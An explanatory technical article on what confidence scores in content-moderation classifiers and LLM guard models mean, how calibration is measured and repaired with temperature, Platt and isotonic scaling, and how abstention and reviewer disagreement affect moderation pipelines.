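# Confidence scores and abstention in content classifiers, and what to do when average confidence is low

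## What a content classifier's confidence score is and how it is used

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a piece of content breaks a rule. Social media platforms run classifiers on posts, comments and images to find hate speech, scams or graphic violence, and companies that offer AI chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Each estimate comes with a number between 0 and 1, usually called a confidence score. Platforms use the score to decide what to do with each item. They also track the average score over thousands or millions of items to detect problems.

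A low average confidence can mean that a classifier is performing poorly, but it can also result from harder content, a change in the number of violations, or a change in the software. Some averages that dashboards label "confidence" should be low. These averages are hard to interpret partly because the word is used for two quantities. The *violation score* is the probability the classifier assigns to an item breaking the rule. *Decision confidence* is the probability it assigns to its decision being correct. This equals the violation score if the classifier flags the item, and one minus that score if it passes the item. A harmless holiday photo might have a violation score of 0.01 and, if the classifier passes it, a decision confidence of 0.99.

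### From score to action

A system separate from the model usually acts on the score. Meta (2022) describes using an AI model to predict whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team. A *threshold* is the violation score at which the enforcement system's action changes.

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) built a small pipeline of this kind. Their detector is a language model further trained to recognise hate speech. The system allows posts with a violation score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80, and sends everything in between to a reviewer, who makes the final decision. One test sentence, "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim", was labelled "non-hate", but the pipeline sent it to review,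 so its score must have been between the two thresholds.

The middle band is very lopsided because the researchers set a stricter limit on missed hateful posts than on wrongly flagged harmless ones. Even a post with a score of 0.05, which the detector rates as 95% likely to be harmless, goes to a person for review. The pipeline sent 13.8% of ordinary English test posts to review, allowed 4.0% of the hateful ones and flagged 6.9% of the non-hateful ones.

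A system with only one threshold has to decide every case itself. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) contrasts this conventional design with a two-threshold one, in which the classifier *abstains* from deciding ambiguous cases and leaves them to a person or a preset default. According to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), platforms have used hate speech classifiers in this way, with review at lower confidence and automatic removal only at a very high level. Where to set that level is a policy choice, and changing it can alter what stays online without altering the scores. Mark Zuckerberg was describing a higher threshold when he announced in January 2025 that Meta would require "much higher confidence before taking down content".

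Some systems use the score to decide which items people review, rather than which to remove. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Pinterest, cheap models and rules first settle the easy cases, and a model that reads images and text together then scores the remaining "grey zone". This second model passes items that score below the threshold and sends the rest to people. It passes 42% of grey-zone items, compared with 20% for the previous module, and people check a sample of what it passes. A Google survey, summarised in Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, found the same division of work between cheap and large models elsewhere, because running a large model on every item would cost too much. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move towards "AI-first enforcement" that still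 leaves the most complex and high-impact decisions to people.

In a cascade like Pinterest's, the easy items have already been filtered out when the second model runs, so its average decision confidence will normally be lower than an average over the whole stream, even if the model is excellent. An average confidence therefore means little unless one knows which items it covers.

### Where the score comes from

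A classifier trained for one task ends in a raw number for each possible label, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software applies a function called softmax, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two labels,

violation score = exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(p)),

where v is the logit for "violation" and p the logit for "permitted". Logits of 2 and 0 give a score of 0.88. Five of the seven classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how automated labels treat online conversations, get their probabilities this way. The study counts a score at or above a classifier's usual threshold as a flag, and for the two models named Detoxify that threshold is 0.6. Softmax guarantees that the probabilities add up to one. It does not guarantee that 88% of the posts with a score of 0.88 break the rule.

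Commercial classifiers often return many scores at once. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free classifier for developers, lists thirteen categories, each with its own score and yes-or-no flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags only the first. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. In an earlier version of its documentation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The performance figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) do not show whether the scores can be read as probabilities, because they measure how well the scores rank violations above permitted items. Halving every score would leave these figures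 unchanged.

A guard model is a language model trained to screen conversations with a chatbot, judging both the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer. Most guards give their verdict as a single token (a word or a piece of one), such as "safe" or "unsafe". The guard assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the score is calculated from the probabilities of the two verdict tokens. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark that compares guards with general language models on the same items, rescales these two probabilities so that they add up to one. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, the violation score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Pinterest's model applies the same formula to "yes" and "no".

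*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a guard on one verdict token rewards shortcuts, such as reacting to the phrase "credit card details" wherever it appears. The paper's alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well the model can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two results. In the paper's tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard, but the team that built LLaDA-Guard made this comparison.

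A general language model has no built-in moderation score, so the user has to extract one. Hu poses each item as a question with two options, (A) flag and (B) do not flag, and also asks the model for its confidence from 1 to 10. This gives two scores, the probability of the chosen option and the model's stated confidence, which may not agree. Sometimes only the stated confidence is available, as with GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models in the benchmark, whose interface does not return token probabilities.

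In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let the LLM give four answers: no, yes, inconclusive for lack of evidence, and inconclusive because the policy is unclear. They then train a second, much simpler model that uses the token probabilities, the stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer to predict whether the verdict is correct. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the item goes to a person. This prediction is a form of decision confidence. It will be high for both obvious violations and obviously harmless posts, so it should not be read as the probability that the content breaks a rule.

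### A stream of 10,000 posts

The effect on errors is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive in a day, and the classifier gives each of them one of three violation scores and flags anything above 0.5. Suppose also that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning they match observed frequencies, so 30% of the posts with a score of 0.30 break the rule.

| Violation score | Posts | Posts that break the rule | Decision | Wrong decisions |
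|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | pass | 90 misses |
| 0.30 | 700 | 210 | pass | 210 misses |
| 0.95 | 300 | 285 | flag | 15 false alarms |
| All | 10,000 | 585 | | 315 |

A *miss* is a violating item that the classifier passes, and a *false alarm* is a permitted item that it flags. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that break the rule, here 585 in 10,000, or 5.85%. The classifier makes 315 mistakes, so it is right about 96.85% of the posts, but it misses 300 of the 585 violations, slightly more than half. A system that passed every post would be right 94.15% of the time.

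Researchers usually report the two errors as rates. The miss rate is the share of violating items that the classifier passes (51% here), and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted items that it flags (15 of 9,415, or 0.16%). The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong (15 of 300, or 5%), and the two can differ greatly when violations are rare. In Hu's benchmark, where about half the items are harmful, the language model OLMo-2-7B has a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%. If those rates carried over to the 10,000 posts, the model would flag about 920 permitted posts and only about 270 violations, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

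The classifier can instead abstain on the 700 posts with a score of 0.30 and send them to human reviewers. *Coverage*, the share of items the system decides automatically, is then 93%. The *selective risk*, the error rate on those items alone, is 105 mistakes in 9,300 decisions, or 1.1%, compared with 3.15% without abstention. Neither measure counts the reviewers' mistakes.

### Three averages under one name

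At least three different averages of these scores can appear on a dashboard as "average confidence".

The first is the mean violation score over all posts. In the toy stream it is (9,000 × 0.01 + 700 × 0.30 + 300 × 0.95) / 10,000 = 0.0585, which is exactly the prevalence. A low value means that few posts break the rule, though someone who saw it reported as "average confidence: 0.06" might well conclude that the classifier was guessing. For its public figures, Meta estimates prevalence (which it counts in views of content, not in posts) from samples that people label, with a second reviewer for some items and a third to break ties. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) combines scores with human labels. Its method sorts items into buckets by score, uses a labelled sample to find the true share of violations in each bucket, and then needs only the number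 of views in each bucket. If the labels showed that 20% of the posts in the 0.30 bucket were violations, instead of 30%, the estimate for the toy stream would drop from 5.85% to 5.15%.

The second average is the mean decision confidence over all posts, (9,000 × 0.99 + 700 × 0.70 + 300 × 0.95) / 10,000 = 0.9685. It estimates accuracy, so a low value means that the system is making many wrong decisions, but it doesn't show whether they are misses or false alarms. Some papers, including one by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues, instead define confidence as the larger of the two class probabilities. The two definitions give the same value when the threshold is 0.5, but they can differ at other thresholds, such as Detoxify's 0.6. At that threshold, a post with a score of 0.55 passes, so the decision confidence is 0.45, while the larger probability is 0.55.

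The third is the mean score of the flagged posts alone, 0.95 in the toy stream. It estimates the share of flags that are right, and when it is low, many of the flags are false alarms. It doesn't measure misses, because missed posts are not flagged. Platforms publish a measured version of this number. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok's EU report for the second half of 2025 put the share of automated enforcement decisions that the company later confirmed as accurate at 97.6%. A system could reach that figure while missing most of the violations on the platform. EU law, in the European Commission's summary, requires reporting of "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation, but that wording alone does not specify which errors to count.

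An average score of 0.70 can mean three different things. If it is the mean violation score, it implies that seven posts in ten break the rule. If it is the mean decision confidence, it implies that three decisions in ten are wrong. If it is the mean score of flagged posts, it implies that three flags in ten are wrong, but it doesn't show how many violations the classifier missed.

All three readings assume calibrated scores, but poor calibration affects some more than others. Suppose that only 60% of the 300 flagged posts are really violations, although the classifier still scores them at 0.95. The three averages stay the same, but true prevalence is now 4.8%, about one percentage point below the first average, and true accuracy is 95.8%, about one point below the second. The share of flags that are right is 60%, which is 35 points below the third average, the one that looks most reassuring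 to a user whose post the system has just removed.

Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 53.6% of the items, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.37 on average.

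## How scores are made to match real error rates

The 0.37 gap between Llama-3.1-8B's confidence and its accuracy is a calibration error. A few hundred labelled items are enough to detect an error that large. Developers can often reduce it without retraining the classifier by passing its scores through a simple formula. The formula corrects the scores but adds no information about which posts break the rule.

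### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(decision is right | decision confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

The upright bar means "given that", so 80% of the decisions made with a confidence of 0.8 must be right. The matching condition for violation scores, P(item breaks the rule | violation score = s) = s, is stricter. With a threshold of 0.5, calibrated violation scores always produce calibrated decision confidence, but decision confidence can also be calibrated when violation scores aren't, because errors on flagged and passed items can cancel out.

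Nobody can check either condition exactly, since few items share exactly the same score. Researchers instead sort the items into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right decisions. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

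Take the toy stream again, in the version where only 60% of the 300 flagged posts are violations although all of them score 0.95.

| Decision confidence | Posts | Right decisions | Accuracy | Gap | Share of posts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (passed) | 9,000 | 8,910 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 (passed) | 700 | 490 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 (flagged) | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.0105 |

The ECE is 0.0105, or about 1%, well below the 4% to 10% that Guo and colleagues typically measured on image and document classifiers. But the confidence of every flag is 35 percentage points too high. The flags barely affect the average because they make up only 3% of the posts. When violations are rare, a platform needs to calculate the ECE separately for flagged and passed items. Here it would be 0.35 for the flags and zero for the passes.

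Hu instead splits the ECE by whether the item is actually harmful. Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items, 0.730 on benign ones, and 0.368 on all items together. The model flags nearly everything, mostly with high confidence, so it is usually right about harmful items and wrong about benign ones. If 95% of the test items were harmful, its overall ECE would be at most about 0.065, and the model would look well calibrated.

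Splitting the ECE by true label can give even a perfectly calibrated classifier a bad result. In the original toy stream, where every score is correct, the ECE on the 585 violations alone is 0.43, because the classifier passed 300 of them with a confidence of 0.70 or 0.99. A high value for one class therefore shows that the classifier makes many confident mistakes on that class. Checking whether the scores are also miscalibrated requires the overall ECE, which is high for Llama too.

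### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE computed from the same data. If none of the 9,000 lowest-scoring posts breaks the rule, the classifier is slightly underconfident about them but still overconfident about the 300 flags. With ten bins of equal width, posts with confidence 0.95 and 0.99 fall in the same bin, so the two errors nearly cancel and the ECE is 0.0015. With twenty bins, they fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.0195, thirteen times as high.

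Using more bins prevents some of this cancelling, but each bin then holds fewer items, so its accuracy depends more on chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier is tested on 200 items, with 20 in each of ten bins and confidence around 0.8, each bin's accuracy will typically differ from its confidence by about 0.07 through chance alone. The measured ECE will therefore be about 0.07, even though the true value is zero. With 1,400 items, it will be about 0.03. For this reason, Hu relies mainly on the ECE over all benchmarks combined.

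*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to calculate how uncertain an estimate is for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. If the interval includes zero, the test data cannot distinguish the model from a calibrated one. The paper also found that the bootstrap, a common method that recalculates the ECE on many random resamples of the test items, gives intervals that miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. Hu used the bootstrap. Its inaccuracy probably matters little for Llama, whose interval runs from 0.343 to 0.395, but it would matter to an operator who wanted to show that a classifier's calibration error was near zero.

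Despite these problems, the ECE is still useful for comparing models on the same data. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculated the ECE and many alternative measures for 117,702 image-classifying networks, using between 5 and 500 bins. Most of the measures ranked the networks similarly. But a network's rank on one dataset often had little relation to its rank on another, so a platform can't infer from a published ECE how well a classifier will be calibrated on the platform's posts.

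### Three ways to repair the scores

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular ways of correcting scores after training, and describes temperature scaling as a simpler relative of Platt scaling. All three adjust the scores without changing the classifier. They need a *calibration set* of labelled items that were not used to train the classifier, and they assume that future items will resemble those in the set.

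**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the earlier example's logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the violation score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. With T = 4, it falls to 0.62. A temperature below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1 instead. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1.

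To find T, the developer tries different values on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label). An item adds 0.01 to the sum being averaged if its true label got a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it got 0.01. An overconfident classifier makes too many mistakes that add large amounts. Raising T shrinks those amounts and slightly increases what the correctly classified items add. The search has a single best answer as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, the best T is zero, which turns every score into complete certainty. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen when the set is too small. In the original toy stream, the classifier is wrong about 3.15% of posts, so a random calibration set of 50 posts has a one in five chance of containing no mistakes.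 A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

Mattei and Loureiro also describe an alternative by Clarté and colleagues, who choose the temperature that makes average decision confidence equal accuracy on the calibration set. This guarantees a match only on that set.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the violation scores, and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 therefore stay the same, but decisions at other thresholds can change, despite the common claim that temperature scaling does not change decisions. The hate speech pipeline of Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues reviews every post that scores between 0.031 and 0.80. If its operators applied a temperature of 2 and kept those thresholds, it would review every post whose original score was between about 0.001 and 0.94. To keep the old decisions, they would have to move the thresholds to 0.15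 and 0.67.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, usually by minimising the same cross-entropy. With z as the difference between the "violation" and "permitted" logits,

new violation score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))).

The factor a plays the same role as 1/T. The constant b moves all the scores up or down, so Platt scaling can correct a classifier that flags too often, which temperature scaling cannot. However, this shift also changes some decisions. Suppose two posts have original scores of 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier flags the first and passes the second with equal confidence. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, the new scores are 0.50 and 0.12. The order of the violation scores is the same, but the decision confidence is now 0.50 for the first post and 0.88 for the second, so a system that reviews the least confident decisions would pick different posts. Mattei and Loureiro prove that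 temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted label.

The constant b also helps when the share of violations in the calibration set differs from that in the real stream. Suppose half the items in the set are violations and the scores are perfectly calibrated on that set. In a stream with the toy example's prevalence of 5.85%, only about 31% of posts with a score of 0.88 would be violations, assuming that violating and permitted posts each look the same as they do in the set. Lowering b by 2.8 would correct this error, which no choice of temperature could fix.

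**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher original score never means a lower chance of a violation. It fits a step function that never decreases and has the smallest possible squared error against the labels. Suppose a calibration set has 100 posts at each of the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and that 10%, 30%, 20% and 70% of them break the rule. The drop from 30% to 20% violates the assumption, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a new score of 0.25. The step function can fit almost any distortion, but it needs enough labels for every step, and it creates ties between posts that had different scores. If no post in the lowest group breaks the rule, that group's new score is exactly zero, which is rarely believable.

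| Method | What it fits | What it can correct | Decisions at a 0.5 threshold | Order of violation scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number, T | scores that are too extreme or too cautious | stay the same | stays the same |
| Platt scaling | two numbers, a and b | the same, plus a lean towards flagging or passing | can change | stays the same if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | a staircase | any distortion that keeps the order | can change | never reverses, but ties appear |

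Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to modern neural networks, although Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Guo's team found that larger networks were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. They attribute the overconfidence to training that continues after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, when it can still lower the cross-entropy by making the probabilities more extreme. On a task with 100 kinds of image, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Temperature scaling had no advantage on the task closest to moderation, sorting sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. It reduced the ECE from 6.6% to 1.8%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.7%, using 872 labelled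 sentences.

### Repairing guard models with the wrong data

Platforms often lack labelled examples of the content they are about to receive. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models under this condition on twelve datasets and found that most were overconfident. Even the best model for users' prompts, WildGuard, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4%, and the best for chatbots' answers, MD-Judge, had 11.4%.

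Accurate classifiers were not always well calibrated. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8%, meaning that it caught most harmful prompts and most of its flags were right, but its ECE was 34.9%. Calibration also varied with which chatbot wrote the text. One guard's ECE was 3.0% on answers from Qwen and 30.1% on answers from Solar.

Liu and colleagues then fitted each guard's temperature on a single small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the other datasets. For chatbots' answers, the average ECE fell by at most 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine guards, while MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature fitted on one kind of content seems to carry over only weakly to another.

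They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard a single space as input and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as a bias to remove. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the method divides its probability of "safe" by 0.905 and that of "unsafe" by 0.095, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A violation score of 0.30 becomes 0.80. In effect, this is Platt scaling with the slope *a* fixed at 1 and the intercept *b* taken from the blank input. On prompts, it slightly improved calibration for five of six guards, but WildGuard's ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. On chatbots' answers, MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

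Guards may have trouble with answers partly because their scores depend on the prompt as well. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's answer with a space, Llama Guard 3 rated the blank answer 62.9% likely to be safe on average after a safe prompt, but only 16.4% after an unsafe one. Rescaling the score cannot fix a guard that responds to the prompt instead of the answer.

### Safety-Flag

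The results look much better when the calibration set comes from the same mix of content as the test set. Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, combines seven existing safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The benchmarks cover pairs of prompts and answers, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, everyday moral judgments, prompts designed to trick chatbots, offensive dialogue and statements about social groups.

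The labels come from the original benchmarks. As a check, Hu had two other language models relabel 150 items. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the Aegis benchmark, so some of the apparent errors on Aegis may be disagreements about the correct label.

Hu fitted one temperature for each of the six general-purpose models on a random half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 different splits. In the table, the first two ECE columns use the token probabilities, and the third uses the confidence the model states in words. The last two columns give the error rate when the model decides every item and when it decides only the half it is most confident about.

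| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | ECE of stated confidence | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.205 | 0.084 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
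| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.464 | 0.332 |

The temperatures, from 2.7 to 9.0, are very high. At Llama's temperature of 9.0, a token probability of 0.99 becomes 0.62. The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and for every model except Llama it is now between 0.035 and 0.051. With about 700 items in the test half, chance alone would produce an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so these models may be close to calibrated on this mix of content.

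Scores that are calibrated on a whole dataset are not necessarily calibrated on each part of it. Before scaling, OLMo's expected calibration error was 0.446 on BeaverTails, the benchmark of prompts and answers, and 0.039 on Aegis, and no single temperature can suit both. The fitted temperature may also depend on the wording of the question. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options, so that (B) meant "flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest, the benchmark with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%. Llama's apparent confidence that these prompts were harmful depended largely on the layout of the question, so a developer who changes the prompt should fit the temperature again.

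Hu also ran four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the one on moral judgments because guards are not built for it. WildGuard and Aegis are each the name of both a benchmark and a guard, and each guard was trained on data that overlaps with the benchmark of the same name.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean) | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.205 |
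| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.076 |

All four guards had a lower ECE than the average general-purpose model. The guards' average ECE was 0.13 on the benchmarks with no known training-data overlap, so overlap doesn't explain their whole advantage. ShieldGemma still missed half the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and better calibration would not add others.

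### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Before any correction, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six general-purpose models, but it was worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Hu measured this separation with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is roughly the average error rate as the system goes from deciding only its most confident items to deciding all of them, so lower is better. For OLMo, the area was 0.246 with token probabilities and 0.305 with stated confidence. For Gemma, it was 0.082 and 0.097.

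One reason is probably that a scale of ten whole numbers leaves many items tied. Once a temperature has corrected the token probabilities, stated confidence loses most of its advantage in calibration too, and its ECE was still lower only for OLMo. A developer with token probabilities and some labelled items should therefore use the token probabilities with a fitted temperature. Stated confidence is a reasonable substitute when the model's provider hides them. Hu also tried asking the model five times and counting how often the answers agreed. This separated errors clearly worse than stated confidence for five of the six models, and about equally well for OLMo.

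### Calibration does not help to find the errors

A classifier could give all 10,000 posts in the original toy stream a violation score of 0.0585, the prevalence. It would pass every post with a decision confidence of 0.9415 and be right 94.15% of the time, so its ECE would be zero. But the scores would be useless for choosing which posts a person should check.

OLMo and Gemma show a milder form of the same problem. OLMo has the lower ECE before scaling, 0.125 against 0.169. But if each model classifies only the half of the items it is most confident about and leaves the rest to people, Gemma's selective risk drops from 0.173 to 0.084, while OLMo's drops only from 0.322 to 0.247. Temperature scaling cannot improve either model's selective risk, because it changes the confidence values but not their order. Abstention still helped all six models, lowering the error rate by between 7.4 and 13.5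 percentage points compared with handing over a random half of the items.

Outside moderation, too, the method that best separates right answers from wrong ones is not always the best calibrated. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 answers to medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the method with the best separation gave the right answer higher confidence 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different method was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.148. When the researchers tuned their methods for separation alone, calibration often became very poor, so they tuned for a weighted mix of the two.

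## Low confidence where people disagree

Decisions can be sorted into right and wrong only if every post has a right answer, but reviewers often disagree about satire, slurs that a targeted group has reclaimed, and coded language, where an innocent-looking phrase carries an insult that only some readers recognise. If half of all reviewers would call a post a violation, a violation score of 0.5 is accurate, and a score of 0.95 would be overconfident even if the platform eventually removed the post.

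### Two reasons for the same score

There are two possible reasons why 700 posts in the toy stream score 0.30. The first is that reviewers agree about every post, with 210 violations and 490 permitted, but the classifier can't tell which are which. More training data, a better model or the rest of the conversation could separate them, and decision confidence would then rise from 0.70 towards 1. The second is that every post splits reviewers, with 30% calling it a violation. More data won't change that, because the reviewers disagree about what the rule means or whom it should protect, so the best possible score is still 0.30.

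Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if a better model could remove it and *aleatoric* if it would remain. Uncertainty about a contested rule fits neither term well, since a better model won't remove it but a policy decision might. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, say that this uncertainty ends only when someone specifies which values come first.

If 30% of the labels on a set of posts are "violation", reviewers may agree about every post, or they may split 30 to 70 on each one. Distinguishing these cases takes at least two independent labels per post. If reviewers agree, the two labels always match. If they split 30 to 70 on every post, the labels conflict on 42% of posts (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Some conflicts in a real sample will be reviewer mistakes, so the conflict rate overstates genuine disagreement.

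### Why the majority vote is a poor reference

Most test sets keep only the majority label. With enough reviewers per post, that label is "permitted" for all 700 split posts, so the classifier is right about every one of them with a confidence of only 0.70, which makes it look underconfident. If a developer recalibrated it against these labels, the 700 scores would move towards zero. Average decision confidence over the whole stream would rise from 0.9685 to 0.9895, although the posts, the decisions and the disagreement among reviewers would be unchanged.

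Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They imagined a classifier whose scores exactly match the share of people who chose each label. It always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. Its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model that matched the majority on only 74% of items, had a better ECE of 0.14.

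Baan and colleagues propose a different standard, under which a classifier is calibrated on an item x if

violation score of x = P(a randomly chosen person labels x a violation),

and likewise for each label when there are more than two. The earlier definition of calibration concerned groups of items with the same score, whereas this one applies to each item separately. A score of 0.30 on all 700 toy posts meets it if every post splits reviewers 30 to 70. It fails on every post if reviewers agree unanimously about the 210 violations and the 490 permitted posts. Temperature scaling also looks much less impressive by this standard. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and the human votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

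Fitting a temperature to majority labels can even worsen calibration against individual people's labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset with one ambiguous cluster, where 70% of labels are one class and 30% another. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the model more confident. Its ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while its ECE against individual people's labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

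A classifier can be calibrated to individual people's labels with only one label per item. On a set of images with about 51 labels each, a temperature fitted to majority labels left an ECE of 4.29% against individual labels. Fitting it to one randomly chosen person's label per image reduced this to 1.53%, about the same as using all the labels (1.51%). A platform that settles conflicting reviews with a tie-breaking vote should therefore keep the original votes and calibrate on those. It doesn't need extra labels for this, but it does need several labels per post to find out which particular posts are contested.

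### Confidence is poor at finding contested posts

A classifier's least confident decisions are not necessarily the ones people disagree about. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a commercial model, anonymised as "System One", on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The model returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. For each comment, Yadav asked it ten yes-or-no questions at once. One was whether the comment was toxic. Six covered particular kinds of toxicity, such as insults, threats and attacks on identity, and three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person.

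This gave two signals of uncertainty. "Native confidence" depends on how far the main toxicity score is from 0.5. The spread over sub-questions is high when several of the six toxicity scores are close to 0.5. Yadav compared the signals using the AUROC, which is the probability that a signal ranks a random comment from the quarter that divided raters most as more uncertain than a random comment from the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Native confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance, and the spread scored 0.75.

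One comment in the audit begins "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". The model gave it a toxicity score of 0.96, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. This gap was typical. On ordinary traffic, when the model scored a comment 0.97, an average of about 49% of raters called it toxic. The failure may therefore be partly ordinary overconfidence. Recalibrating the scores to match the share of raters who call a comment toxic would move many of these comments close to 0.5.

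The choice of sub-questions mattered a great deal. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets had an AUROC of only 0.52, even though the sarcasm question picked out many of the difficult comments. Any three of the six toxicity questions had a higher AUROC.

Native confidence was still the better guide to serious mistakes. Yadav assumed that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and that a human review is half as bad as a false alarm. Averaged over different amounts of review, the penalty was 0.504 when people reviewed the comments with the lowest native confidence, 0.542 for those with the highest spread, and 0.546 for comments chosen at random. Under these assumptions, reviewing evenly split comments is a poor use of reviewers' time, because removing one automatically has an expected penalty of half a false alarm, the same as reviewing it.

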